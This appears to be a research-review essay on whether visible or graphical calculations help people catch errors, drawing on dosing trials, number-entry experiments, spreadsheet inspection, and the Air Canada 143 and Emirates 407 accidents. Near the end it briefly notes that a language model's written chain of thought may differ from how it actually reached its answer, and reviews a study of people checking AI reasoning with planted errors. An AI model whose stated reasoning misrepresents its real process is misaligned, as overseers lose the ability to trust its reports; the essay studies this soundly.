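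Results from nursing students are mixed. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* covers three studies of calculators. Grugnetti and colleagues found that students with calculators did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Tarnow and West found no significant difference. Shockley and colleagues found that calculator users made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, such as setting up the wrong calculation. This pattern fits the instructors' worry about button pushing, though only one of the three studies found it.

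### The 1994 study

*Surface area estimation* (1994), in a journal of children's medicine, reports the opposite result from the nomogram trials. Doctors base some drug doses on the area of a patient's skin, which they estimate from height and weight. Ten people worked through three sheets of ten such problems, by nomogram and by formula on a pocket calculator. They made 30 serious errors with the nomogram and 3 with the formula. The nomogram also took longer, at 7.6 minutes a sheet compared with 4.27 for the formula.

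If all ten people did every sheet both ways, there were 300 estimates with each method, and the serious error rates were 10% with the nomogram and 1% with the calculator. One person who consistently misread the chart could have made most of the 30 nomogram errors, but the gap is still large. Each estimate also took about 46 seconds with the nomogram and 26 with the calculator, which suggests that people found this chart harder to use. The anaesthetists were about equally fast with both methods.

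Chart design is a likely reason for the difference. Traditional surface-area charts often fit everyone from babies to large adults on one page, with pounds printed beside kilograms and inches beside centimetres. A common formula multiplies height by weight, divides by 3,600 and takes the square root. For a child who is 110 centimetres tall and weighs 19 kilograms, it gives 0.76 square metres. Someone who finds 19 on the pounds scale by mistake gets 0.51, a third too low, and the ruler's position looks normal. The burns and anaesthetic nomograms, by contrast, were new charts, each made for one task.

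The task also suited the calculator because people applied the same formula repeatedly and could settle into a routine. In the anaesthetists' trial, the formulation varied, which gave calculator users more to mix up. Training may have mattered too, since people testing a chart for its designers could well get a better introduction to it. These explanations can't be separated using these studies, but the 1994 result shows that graphical methods don't always lead to fewer serious errors.

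### Tools made for one calculation

Another advantage of the burns and anaesthetic nomograms is that the formula is built into the chart, while someone with an ordinary calculator must enter every factor and choose every operation. The E6B has a similar advantage for wind problems, but so does an electronic flight computer. A fair test would therefore compare a nomogram with an app made for the same calculation.

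Such apps can prevent many errors. In *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors* (Siebert, Bloudeau and colleagues, 2021), 150 Swiss paramedics treated a manikin representing an 18-month-old child in cardiac arrest. Each prepared four drugs, either in the usual way or with a dosing app after five minutes of training on it. A preparation counted as an error if the dose was more than 10% off, if the paramedic could not do the calculation without help, or, for one of the drugs, if it was diluted wrongly. Paramedics made errors in 62.8% of preparations by the usual methods and 5.7% with the app. All 76 who worked in the usual way made at least one error, compared with 14 of the 74 who used the app.

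An app can make gross errors rare without making the remaining ones any smaller. Eight of the doses prepared with the app were overdoses. Half of these were too high by about 175% or more, and the largest was ten times the prescribed dose.

Stefani, Fubini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)*, tested an app for the same kind of calculation as the anaesthetic nomogram. They gave 50 anaesthesiologists ten written cases and assigned half of the doctors to use the app. The app group exceeded the maximum dose in 12.0% of answers, compared with 79.2% for the group using their usual methods. Both groups took just under two minutes a case.

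The 79.2% overstates the problem because Stefani and colleagues took the maximum doses from their own app's rules, which lower the limit for age, pregnancy, certain illnesses and other drugs. A doctor who calculated correctly but used a less cautious rule could still be counted as having given an overdose. With limits based on body weight alone, the overdose rates were 3.2% with the app and 38.0% without it. That comparison also favours the app, because its stricter rules often give a dose far below the weight limit. In one case, the app's maximum was 115 milligrams and the weight limit was 240, so a user could double the app's answer and stay under the weight limit.

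Some people in the trial gave extremely high answers, probably because they confused milligrams with millilitres. The app displays millilitres, but half of the cases asked for milligrams, so a user could copy a correct number but give it in the wrong unit.

None of these trials compares a nomogram with an app made for the same calculation, and comparing results across the trials is risky because they used different control groups and definitions of error. Parush and colleagues tested a graphic dose calculator for paramedics in 2020, but they compared it with a handbook. They found the calculator faster, according to the review *Identifying the data elements and functionalities of clinical decision support systems*. The large gains with apps suggest that building in the formula prevents many errors even without a graphical display. Having the formula built in could therefore account for much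 of the nomogram's lead over ordinary calculators.

Ordinary calculators could improve too. According to Swansea University's *safer human computer interaction for healthcare*, Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) found in laboratory experiments and simulations that a better design for entering numbers can halve the number of tenfold errors.

Building in the formula also creates a risk. If the formula is wrong, every user gets the same wrong answer, as McAlindon's students did. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* cites earlier research that found a few calculation errors in medical apps, concentrated in particular calculators. It also argues that an app with flawless arithmetic can still be unsafe, for instance if a doctor applies the wrong protocol to a malnourished child.

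### Prevention or detection?

Theron and colleagues conclude that the nomogram is a quick way of "detecting and preventing" large errors. The trial found fewer large errors in the final answers but did not test detection separately.

Williams and Walker suggest using their nomogram to cross-check doses that staff have calculated electronically. This could work well even if people are no better at spotting a mistake on a chart, because two different methods seldom produce the same error. In the burns trial, 14.3% of calculator answers and 1.2% of nomogram answers were wrong by at least half. If those errors were independent, both answers would be that far off in only about one case in 600, and even then they would rarely match.

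Repeating the calculation on the calculator would also expose many typing errors. But if a doctor misjudged the burn as 60% of the body instead of 30%, the calculator and the nomogram would both give double the correct amount of fluid, so comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

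## Why do some displays make people notice errors?

The nomogram trials counted the wrong answers that remained at the end, so they can't show what makes someone notice a mistake. Other experiments have tested possible causes separately. An answer may clash with what the person expected, the device may make them look at the answer at the right moment, or a slower tool may give them more time to notice.

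### Expecting a different answer

Instructors who defend the E6B say that calculator users accept absurd answers. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested how readily students accept wrong answers by programming an on-screen calculator to give them. In the first study, 120 students worked on six problems with a calculator that inflated two of the answers by 15%. For 1994 − 1942, it displayed 60 instead of 52.

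LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious if the student retyped the whole calculation or ignored the calculator and entered the correct answer. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction did either, and only 8 of the 109 who used it for a division did. Hardly anyone retyped these calculations when the calculator worked properly, so retyping was not just a habit. The counts would not include a student who felt uneasy but did nothing.

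In the second study, with 120 new students, the calculator more than doubled the same two answers by adding 120%. It also gave one answer the wrong sign and added 3 to another. The third study repeated this with 122 students and offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer displayed | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
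| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 | – |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 | – |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 | 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 | 36 of 94 |

The prize did not significantly change how often students were suspicious. Across the four problems, they were suspicious in 137 of 368 cases without it and 146 of 359 with it. A small chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive, but students in the third study scored higher on a separate numeracy test than those in the first two, so they may have been trying harder. If so, they put the extra effort into solving problems rather than doubting the calculator.

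Students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to be suspicious in all three studies, although they used the calculator just as much as the others.

The wording of the problem also affected students' suspicion. Some students saw "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?" and others had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The real-world wording made no difference in the first study, which is not surprising, since the calculator gave her age as 60, an ordinary age for a grandmother. In the second and third studies, where the calculator gave her age as 114, the real-world wording clearly increased suspicion. Among students who saw only the arithmetic, these much larger errors did not cause significantly more suspicion than the 15% errors in the first study.

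That last result suggests that an error's size alone does not make it easy to recognise. The students needed to know something about the quantity to notice that its size was wrong. Pilots have that knowledge if they know their aircraft's usual speed and fuel consumption, whichever device they use.

An E6B user has to estimate the answer roughly to place the decimal point. For 6,766 ÷ 12, someone might estimate 600, which would give them reason to question an answer of 1,240 but not 648. No group in these studies used a slide rule or any other graphical tool, so we don't know whether having to estimate would have made these students more suspicious.

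### What a drawing can add

If people rarely form an expectation on their own, a drawing might help by showing them the relevant comparison. The best-known account of how this works is Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). It compares models of problem solving that use the same information, either written as a sequence of sentences or arranged by location in a diagram. The diagram often shows things that a reader of the sentences would have to work out.

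In the reversed-wind example from the first section, a pilot who has only the figures must think to compare the two speeds, while the drawing already shows them side by side as lengths.

But Larkin and Simon point out that every diagram makes some conclusions easy to see, and that these aren't necessarily the useful ones. The E6B's drawing, for instance, makes it easy to notice a wind drawn on the wrong side, but not one drawn at the wrong strength.

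Drawings can also spare the user from having to remember rules. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) studied versions of one task that put different amounts of the information in the outside world. These differences affected how well people solved the problem, according to a summary in *Employing Number-Based Graphical Representations to Enhance the Effects of Visual Check* (Tu, Oladimeji and colleagues, 2015). Someone calculating a groundspeed on paper has to remember to subtract the headwind, whereas the E6B's geometry subtracts it. The E6B therefore prevents this error rather than helping the pilot notice it.

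A diagram can also show the consequences of a change immediately, as *Diagrams about Thoughts about Thoughts about Diagrams* explains. If a pilot corrects the wind speed halfway down a written calculation, the old groundspeed stays on the page until someone recalculates it. When the pilot moves the mark on an E6B and slides the card to match, the old groundspeed disappears.

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) applied similar thinking to control rooms. They wanted displays to show the constraints a working system obeys, so that operators could see when one was broken. Suppose 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, so the contents should rise by 4 litres a minute. If the tank leaks 4 litres a minute, the level stays still, but separate gauges for inflow, outflow and level may all show ordinary values. A display that puts the expected rise beside the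 actual one makes the leak visible.

The E6B can't reveal errors this way, although its wind triangle also depicts a constraint. The tank display compares three independent measurements, which can disagree. On the E6B, the pilot enters the wind, course and airspeed, and the remaining values are derived from them, so the triangle always closes, even if the wind is wrong. A moving map that showed planned groundspeed beside GPS groundspeed would be closer to the tank display.

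These theories give reasons why a drawing could help people notice errors, but they don't establish how often it does. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote an earlier complaint that nobody clearly understands how pictures help people understand text. They think the complaint applies equally to problem solving with graphics, partly because graphics vary so much in form.

### Where people look

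A display can help people notice errors only if they look at it. Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2011) studied this in *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection*, using on-screen versions of the controls on two infusion pumps, which deliver a drug at whatever rate the staff enter. One set of controls had an ordinary numeric keypad, and the other had keys that raised or lowered the displayed number in large or small steps.

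Each of 22 people entered the same 100 numbers with both, using a mouse. On four entries near the end, the software made one key press count twice, a fault that also happens on real keypads. An eye-tracker recorded where people looked. Oladimeji and colleagues left four people out of the main analysis, three because the tracker recorded too little and one because of an unusually high error rate.

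| | Keypad | Up and down keys |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors per person | 3.61 | 1.56 |
| Undetected planted errors per person, out of 4 | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Mean size of an undetected error | 70.91 | 0.93 |
| Total time looking at the keys | 271 seconds | 186 seconds |
| Total time looking at the display | 26 seconds | 553 seconds |
| Time per entry | 1.65 seconds | 8.2 seconds |

With the keypad, people looked at the display for about a quarter of a second per number. They missed 43% of the planted errors, compared with 7% when they used the up and down keys.

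People using the up and down keys have to look at the display to know when to stop. They often overshot the number they wanted and came back, correcting themselves 74 times on average, compared with 7 on the keypad. An extra step from a faulty key would have looked like another overshoot. In effect, they check the number against the target as they enter it, whereas keypad users can enter a number without checking it.

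Missing decimal points are another explanation for the difference in the size of errors. All the numbers were between 0 and 10, so an average error of 70.91 must come mainly from these omissions. People left out the point 28 times on the keypad and never with the up and down keys, because that display always included one. The design prevented the largest errors, so nobody had to notice them. But wrong digits and swapped digits were more common with the up and down keys, and one person using them repeatedly entered numbers like 7.04 for 7.4.

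This experiment is evidence that a control can direct attention to the result. It is not evidence that pictures help, because both devices displayed ordinary digits. The E6B may have a similar effect, since a pilot has to look at the wind mark to slide the card into place. But a pilot concentrating on getting the mark onto the 100-knot arc may still not check whether it is on the correct side.

Using a mouse may also have exaggerated the difference. Someone clicking on a picture of a keypad has to watch the keys, but many people can use a real keypad by touch while looking at the display.

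### A second form to compare

Tu and colleagues tried adding a drawing to each number. The digits and the decimal point each have their own place on a circle, and arrows join these places in the order the characters appear in the number. The number to copy appears beside its drawing. As the user types, a second drawing grows next to the typed number, and if the two drawings differ, there is an error.

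This method marks the decimal point with a solid shape at the top of the circle, which is much easier to see than a dot between two digits. It isn't graphical in the sense used for the E6B and nomograms, because a larger value doesn't look larger. The figure for 68, for example, is no bigger than the one for 6.8.

Thirty-two people each copied 104 numbers on a touchscreen keypad, half of them with the figures and half without. Those without the figures confirmed 41 wrong entries, and those with them confirmed 14. With the figures, the error rate was 60% lower, but the average entry took 38% longer (5.0 seconds instead of 3.7). Every type of error was less common with the figures, including missing decimal points, which fell from four to one.

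The evidence is weaker than a 60% reduction suggests. Ten people made all 41 errors in one group, and seven made all 14 in the other. Tu and colleagues report the difference as significant, but their test statistic of 1.78 passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the figures can't increase errors.

An earlier experiment by Tu and colleagues also suggests that the figures are not much easier to compare than digits. Sixteen people judged whether two numbers, or two figures, were the same. They were wrong 2.0% of the time with numbers and 1.6% with figures, a difference that could easily be chance. They compared the figures faster than the numbers when the numbers had seven or eight digits, but slower when they had two or three.

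Tu and colleagues suggest that the figures helped by making people look at both of them again. People copying plain digits can instead check them against their memory of the number, which may already be wrong, but they are unlikely to memorise an unfamiliar pattern of lines.

This kind of check only works when there is a correct version to compare with. A nurse copying a prescription has one, and a pilot copying a fuel flow from the aircraft's handbook might too. A pilot calculating a heading does not, so drawing the wrong answer as a figure would not reveal the error.

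### Is slowness the real cause?

The up and down keys took five times as long as the keypad, and the figures took 38% longer than plain digits. Oladimeji and colleagues acknowledge that this slowness might explain their result. If so, designers could get the same benefit from any display by making people wait.

Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Now Check Your Input*, tested the effect of a forced wait. Students copied six-digit numbers, and after each one the program moved their entry to a second box, with an instruction to check it. The Confirm button stayed locked for 0, 3 or 6 seconds, depending on the group. In 16 of 240 entries, the program secretly swapped two digits.

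Students corrected 34% of these planted errors with no wait, 62% with a three-second wait and 65% with a six-second wait. Everyone saw the same display, so the improvement must have come from the wait. The three-second wait cut the share of missed errors by about two-fifths, not far from the 60% reduction Tu and colleagues found with their figures. Their users spent more than half of their extra time between typing the last digit and confirming the number, when they would have been checking it. A fair test of the figures would give the group with plain digits an equally long pause.

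Other experiments show that slowness alone is not enough. Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues again compared a keypad with up and down keys, but used a physical keyboard and had people play Tetris during some of the entries, in *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*. The up and down keys took 25.45 seconds per number and the keypad 4.95, yet the error rates were practically identical, at 1.41% and 1.36%. People confirmed about three-quarters of the numbers without looking at the display again after the last key press. This experiment had no planted errors, so it could have missed a difference in how often people noticed errors.

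*A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2013) compared five designs on a purpose-built device with real keys and a dial. Each of 33 people entered 20 numbers with each design, for a total of 660 entries per design.

| Design | Time per entry | Undetected errors | Wrong by more than a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad | 4.1 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Up and down keys for each digit | 6.8 seconds | 16 | 3 |
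| Arrow keys with a cursor | 8.0 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Dial | 10.7 seconds | 21 | 5 |
| Up and down keys for the whole number | 16.4 seconds | 11 | 1 |

The slowest design was not the most accurate, and the fastest, the keypad, had fewer errors than three of the others. Only the difference in errors between the arrow keys and the dial was statistically significant, so the rest of the ranking may be due to chance. As in 2011, errors on the keypad were large. All four keypad errors were off by more than a factor of two, whereas most errors on the slower designs were small.

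In the burns trial, too, pen and paper was by far the slowest method and produced the most errors. When LaCour and colleagues made their calculator wait four seconds before displaying an answer, students were no more suspicious.

These results are consistent if time helps only when people use it to compare the answer with something. Gould's students had the correct number on the screen and were told to check it. LaCour's students could check the answer only against their own expectations, and they waited before they saw the wrong answer, not after.

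People can also make fewer errors without taking much longer. In *Increasing Accuracy by Decreasing Presentation Quality in Transcription Tasks*, Soboczenski, Cairns and Cox (2013) had three groups of ten people copy numbers for five minutes. The group shown black digits made 28 errors, the group shown grey digits made 12, and the group shown very pale grey digits made 4. The group with the palest digits entered 12% fewer numbers than the group with black ones, but the difference was not statistically significant in groups this small. Soboczenski and colleagues think people process digits more carefully when they are hard to read. They acknowledge that the benefit may wear off with practice, and it was not significant in a pilot study with even fainter digits.

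Effort spent operating a device doesn't necessarily make its user more careful about the result, so the E6B's awkwardness may not help protect pilots from errors. The Iowa State students found the E6B hard to use and still got about half of their answers wrong.

Extra review time can also help more when it is spent on the uncertain parts. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) describes a test in which people listened to a computer read back its transcription of speech. When the computer slowed the whole readback, listeners detected errors with 76% accuracy. When it slowed only the words with low confidence scores, accuracy was 85%, and the review took 7% longer than at normal speed.

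Outside a laboratory, people may not use a wait to check their work. Gould and colleagues repeated their experiment online with 202 paid workers and waits of up to 10 seconds. Longer waits still led to more corrections, but the effect was much weaker. Nearly half of the workers switched to another window during at least one wait, and they switched more often when the waits were longer. A pilot setting an E6B can't easily do something else at the same time, but spends most of that time lining up and reading scales rather than checking the answer.

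## Which errors survive when every step can be seen?

People can check every step of a calculation and still miss an error if they all believe the same wrong number. This happened with Air Canada Flight 143 on 23 July 1983. Two pilots and two technicians in Montreal worked out in writing how much fuel to load, and the Boeing 767 took off with about half of what it needed.

### The fuel on Flight 143

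The aircraft's fuel gauges were blank. The airline's rules required at least two of the three gauges to work, so the aircraft should have stayed on the ground. But the captain wrongly believed that he could fly if the crew measured the fuel by hand, which they did with calibrated sticks that give the depth of fuel in each tank.

George Lockwood, the judge who led the public inquiry, reconstructed the calculation in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985). The sticks read 62 and 64 centimetres, which meant a total of 7,682 litres according to a conversion table. The flight plan called for at least 22,300 kilograms, so the crew needed to know how much a litre of fuel weighs, and the fueller gave them the figure 1.77.

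| | As the crew worked it out | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 13,597 "kg" | 6,180 kg |
| Weight still to add | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| Volume to order | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

A litre of jet fuel weighs about 1.77 pounds, or about 0.8 kilograms. Most of Air Canada's aircraft measured fuel in pounds, so 1.77 was usually the right number, but the new 767s used kilograms. The crew rounded the order to 5,000 litres, a quarter of the correct amount. Their factor was only 2.2 times too high, but they used it twice, first overestimating the weight of the fuel in the tanks and then underestimating the volume they still had to add.

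All four men took part. First Officer Quintal multiplied the figures by hand. Bourbeau, one of the technicians, started his own calculation but gave up, and later said he might have made the same mistake. Ouellet, the other technician, came closest to catching the error. He had an idea that the result needed to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he didn't know the exact figure, ran out of paper and left the others to finish. Captain Pearson then went over the numbers with what he called his Jeppesen computer and told the others they looked "mathematically correct".

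He was right about the arithmetic. A technician who watched him repeat the check in Ottawa called the device a circular slide rule, so it was probably a mechanical flight computer like the E6B. It didn't prevent the error, because multiplying by 1.77 gives the same result on a slide rule as on a calculator. The rough estimate that instructors recommend would not have helped either. Rounding the numbers to 7,700 and 1.8 gives about 14,000, which agrees with the wrong answer.

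The stop in Ottawa gave the crew another chance to catch the error. Technicians measured the tanks again and found 11,430 litres, and the fueller there supplied a factor of 1.78. Pearson got over 20,000, about what the crew expected after the first leg, and nobody was alarmed. The new measurement could have exposed a leak or a short delivery, but not the wrong factor, because the crew converted it with practically the same factor.

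Checking whether the factor was plausible would have caught the error. Jet fuel is lighter than water, and a litre of water weighs one kilogram, so a litre of fuel cannot weigh 1.77 kilograms. But the fuellers supplied the number without a unit and called it "specific gravity", which Lockwood points out was wrong. Specific gravity compares a liquid's density with that of water, and for fuel it has to be less than 1. One of the Ottawa technicians remembered Pearson's result only as "units of fuel". A defender of visible steps could therefore fairly argue that the crew saw only part of each step. If someone had written "1.77 pounds per litre", the next line would have had to be in pounds.

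That same morning in Edmonton, another crew had done the calculation correctly for the same aircraft. The fueller, Paul Wood, routinely converted kilograms to litres to check whether his truck was running short. The Edmonton crew had the same sticks and tables as the crew in Montreal, but they knew what number to expect. Captain Weir knew from experience that the factor was around 0.8, and he and his first officer checked the load in about a minute and a half.

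Flight 143 lost both engines on the way to Edmonton. Pearson, who also flew gliders, landed the plane on a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Gimli Glider*, a worksheet based on the accident, attributes it to a mix-up of units. Lockwood thought that explanation too simple, because Air Canada had not trained anyone to do the calculation on the 767 or made anyone responsible for it. The airline later amended its fuel charts to simplify the conversion, according to Lockwood's *Recommendations* (1985). This change should prevent some errors, even if it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to notice.

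### The take-off weight on Flight 407

The pilots of Emirates Flight 407 could not follow the steps of their calculation. On the night of 20 March 2009, they were preparing to fly an Airbus A340 from Melbourne to Dubai and used a laptop to calculate take-off speeds and engine settings from the aircraft's weight and the conditions. The first officer meant to enter a weight of 362.9 tonnes but entered 262.9. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) that he had most likely pressed the 2 instead of the 3 beside it.

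Investigators later entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops.

| | 262.9 tonnes | 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Last speed at which to abandon take-off | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Safe climbing speed after an engine failure | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Temperature setting for the engines | 74°C | 43°C |
| "Green dot" speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

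Pilots use the temperature setting to reduce engine wear. They enter a temperature higher than the real one, so the engines produce less thrust. Green dot speed is the most efficient flying speed with the flaps and wheels up.

The weight was 28% too low, but the speed for raising the nose was only 10% too low. Lift increases with the square of speed, so an aircraft that is 28% lighter can fly about 15% slower with the same flap setting. The laptop also gave a smaller flap setting for the lighter weight, which raised the take-off speeds. The large error in the input therefore made only a fairly small difference to the speeds the pilots had to judge.

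With the wrong settings, the aircraft accelerated too slowly. The first officer raised the nose too early, and the tail hit the runway. The captain selected full thrust, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway before lifting off, then struck several antennas. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely back in Melbourne.

According to the ATSB, the speeds didn't look wrong because the pilots were used to seeing many different ones. The captain and first officer said the figures had become "just numbers". The pilots flew three types of Airbus, and over the previous two months their take-off weights had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes and their take-off speeds had varied by more than 50 knots. Speed was only weakly related to weight, because it also depended on the runway, the weather and the flap setting. All four pilots on board, including the relief crew, had seen figures very similar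 to the wrong ones on this type of aircraft.

The slow acceleration didn't feel wrong to them either. Pilots often take off with reduced thrust, so an aircraft may not accelerate as its weight would suggest. This aircraft weighed 8% more on its flight from Auckland than on its flight there, but its peak acceleration was only slightly more than half as great.

The first officer thought the temperature setting seemed high, but he was distracted and did not follow it up.

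The laptop hid the calculation, but the error was in the input, which the pilots could see. If the laptop had displayed every step, the steps would have followed correctly from 262.9 tonnes, just as the fuel calculation in Montreal followed correctly from 1.77. The pilots did say they felt "out of the loop" when they used the laptop, and the captain said that, in his experience, its figures were always right. The paper charts it replaced had made pilots work through the calculation, although the ATSB notes that the charts also gave them more opportunities to make mistakes.

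Unlike the crew of Flight 143, these pilots had the correct weight in front of them, in the aircraft's own flight computer. The airline's procedures required them to compare the two systems, but they left out one spoken comparison while the cockpit was busy. Later, the first officer read out the weight from the flight plan, where he had copied 262.9 from the laptop. He said 326.9, corrected himself to 362.9, and changed the written 2 to a 3, thinking he had miscopied it.

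The last check compared the two green dot speeds, which should have agreed to within 2 knots. The first officer read out 265 from the aircraft's computer, and the captain accepted it, although the laptop had given 225. The ATSB suggests he may have been watching for a difference in the last digit, which was 5 in both. A graphical display might have helped, but only if it showed both speeds on the same scale, where the gap would have been clear. Each speed is ordinary on its own.

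### How many errors do spreadsheet inspectors find?

Accidents are a poor guide to how often checking fails, because investigators rarely study the flights where it worked. Both pilots of Flight 407, for example, had seen the airline's procedures catch laptop errors before. Experiments with spreadsheets give a better idea of the failure rate. Anyone can click on a spreadsheet cell and read its formula, so the steps are about as visible as they can be in any calculation.

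*Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review by the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko, reports that people get 95% to 98% of formulas right when they write them. But inspectors working alone found only 50% to 60% of the errors that experimenters had planted, even though they looked at every formula. At those rates, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would start with two to five errors, and one inspector would miss one or two of them.

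Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the missed errors either. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from hurrying. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors.

More experienced people did worse on a different spreadsheet. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a 2004 study by Anderson in which 65 people, with an average of nearly seven years' experience, looked for 15 planted errors. They found an average of 37% of the errors, but the rate depended heavily on the type of error.

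| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% |
| Formula contains the number 25 instead of cell C25 | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Mistyped number in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% |

A number stored as text can look like any other number, but the spreadsheet may leave it out of a total. Checking software was much better at catching this error, finding it 82% of the time. It never caught the mistyped number, which is closer to what went wrong on the two flights. A program can check what type of data a cell holds, but it can't tell that 262.9 should be 362.9 without something to compare it with.

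Proofreaders show a similar pattern. According to *Thinking is Bad*, they catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that make another word, such as "love" for "live".

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people make naturally. To test this, Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets containing mistakes that earlier students had made. The inspectors' success rates were comparable to those in studies with planted errors, so the way experimenters choose errors probably doesn't fully explain the low rates.

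More inspectors help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Panko's review reports that in software inspection, individuals detect 40% to 60% of errors and groups detect 70% to 80%. If three people each found half of the errors independently, together they would find 87.5%. Group sizes vary, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find. On Flight 143, four people worked from the same wrong factor, and a fifth who also trusted the fueller would not have changed the result.

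None of these spreadsheet experiments included a group that saw only the final figures, so they don't show that readable formulas are useless. Someone who saw only the totals would presumably have found far fewer errors. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, considered cell-by-cell inspection the only technique shown to be effective, though Aurigemma and Panko report that a commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people an average of about 50 hours each. The detection rates from the experiments also don't include how often inspectors rejected correct formulas.

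### Four conditions

Nobody seems to have tested a general rule for when visibility helps people notice errors. The evidence so far suggests four conditions, which are an inference from these accidents and experiments:

1. The display shows the calculation that actually produced the answer.
2. A serious error looks different from a correct result.
3. The checker looks at the part of the display where the error is.
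4. The checker has an expectation that does not depend on the same mistake.

The fourth condition distinguishes the crew in Edmonton from the crew in Montreal. It is also consistent with the experiment using a calculator that gave wrong answers, in which students were more suspicious of a wrong answer when it implied that a grandmother was 114 years old. Repeating a calculation with the same inputs does not provide an independent expectation of the answer, however many people do it. Even a proof that a computer has checked line by line can start from a wrong premise.

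The pilots of Flight 407 had an independent figure to compare with the laptop's, but they did not compare the two properly. That failed to meet the third condition, which has the most direct experimental support. People whose controls made them watch the display missed far fewer planted errors than people using a keypad.

Graphical methods have an advantage in meeting the second condition, as when the wind mark on an E6B is on the wrong side. A drawing is not always necessary, since Weir had only figures but knew the right factor. It is also not enough if it faithfully shows a false premise. A bar chart of the fuel on Flight 143 would have shown 13,597 "kilograms" as a bar of ordinary length.

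The first condition is easy to overlook because an E6B, a written sum and a spreadsheet normally meet it automatically. The flight plan on Flight 407 stopped meeting it when the first officer changed the 2 to a 3. After that, the page showed the correct weight beside speeds that the laptop had calculated from the wrong one, so someone checking the weight on that page would have found no error. A language model's chain of thought could have the same fault if the model reached its answer in a different way from the one it wrote down.

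## Do people catch more AI mistakes when they see the reasoning?

In several experiments, people accepted more of an AI system's correct answers when they saw its reasoning. There is much less evidence that they rejected more of its wrong ones. People seem to find more errors when the same reasoning is laid out better, but this doesn't show how they would have done without any reasoning. In all of these experiments, people judged the reasoning they were shown, which may or may not have produced the answer.

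### Four displays of the same solution

The clearest success comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long. Every student got ten solutions. One was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error:

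- a slip in arithmetic
- a miscount
- a wrong value taken from the problem
- a step that contradicted another
- a missing step
- an invented fact
- a wrong unit conversion
- a wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying
- a wrong formula

The students said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

Each student used one of four displays. Plain text looked like an ordinary chatbot answer. Interactive text revealed the steps one at a time, with the important numbers highlighted. The code-like display showed each step as a line that calculated a named variable. The graph showed each value in a box, with lines to the results that depended on it.

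| Display | Correct verdicts | Correct step named | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

One of the problems asks for the area of a bathroom floor with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a solution converts the width to feet but not the length. In text, it might read, "The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 120 inches. The area is 5 × 120 = 600 square feet." The multiplication is right, and the error is easy to miss.

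A graph would show the width in three boxes leading to the area: 10 tiles, 60 inches and 5 feet. It would show the length in only two, 20 tiles and 120 inches. A reader could notice the missing box without following the arithmetic.

But the graph shows how the steps depend on each other, not how large the quantities are. The box for 600 square feet is no bigger than a box for 50. A scale drawing of the floor, marked off in one-foot squares, would show quantities to scale as the E6B's wind triangle does, and the reader could count five rows of ten. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the pilots' claim that seeing quantities as lengths exposes mistakes.

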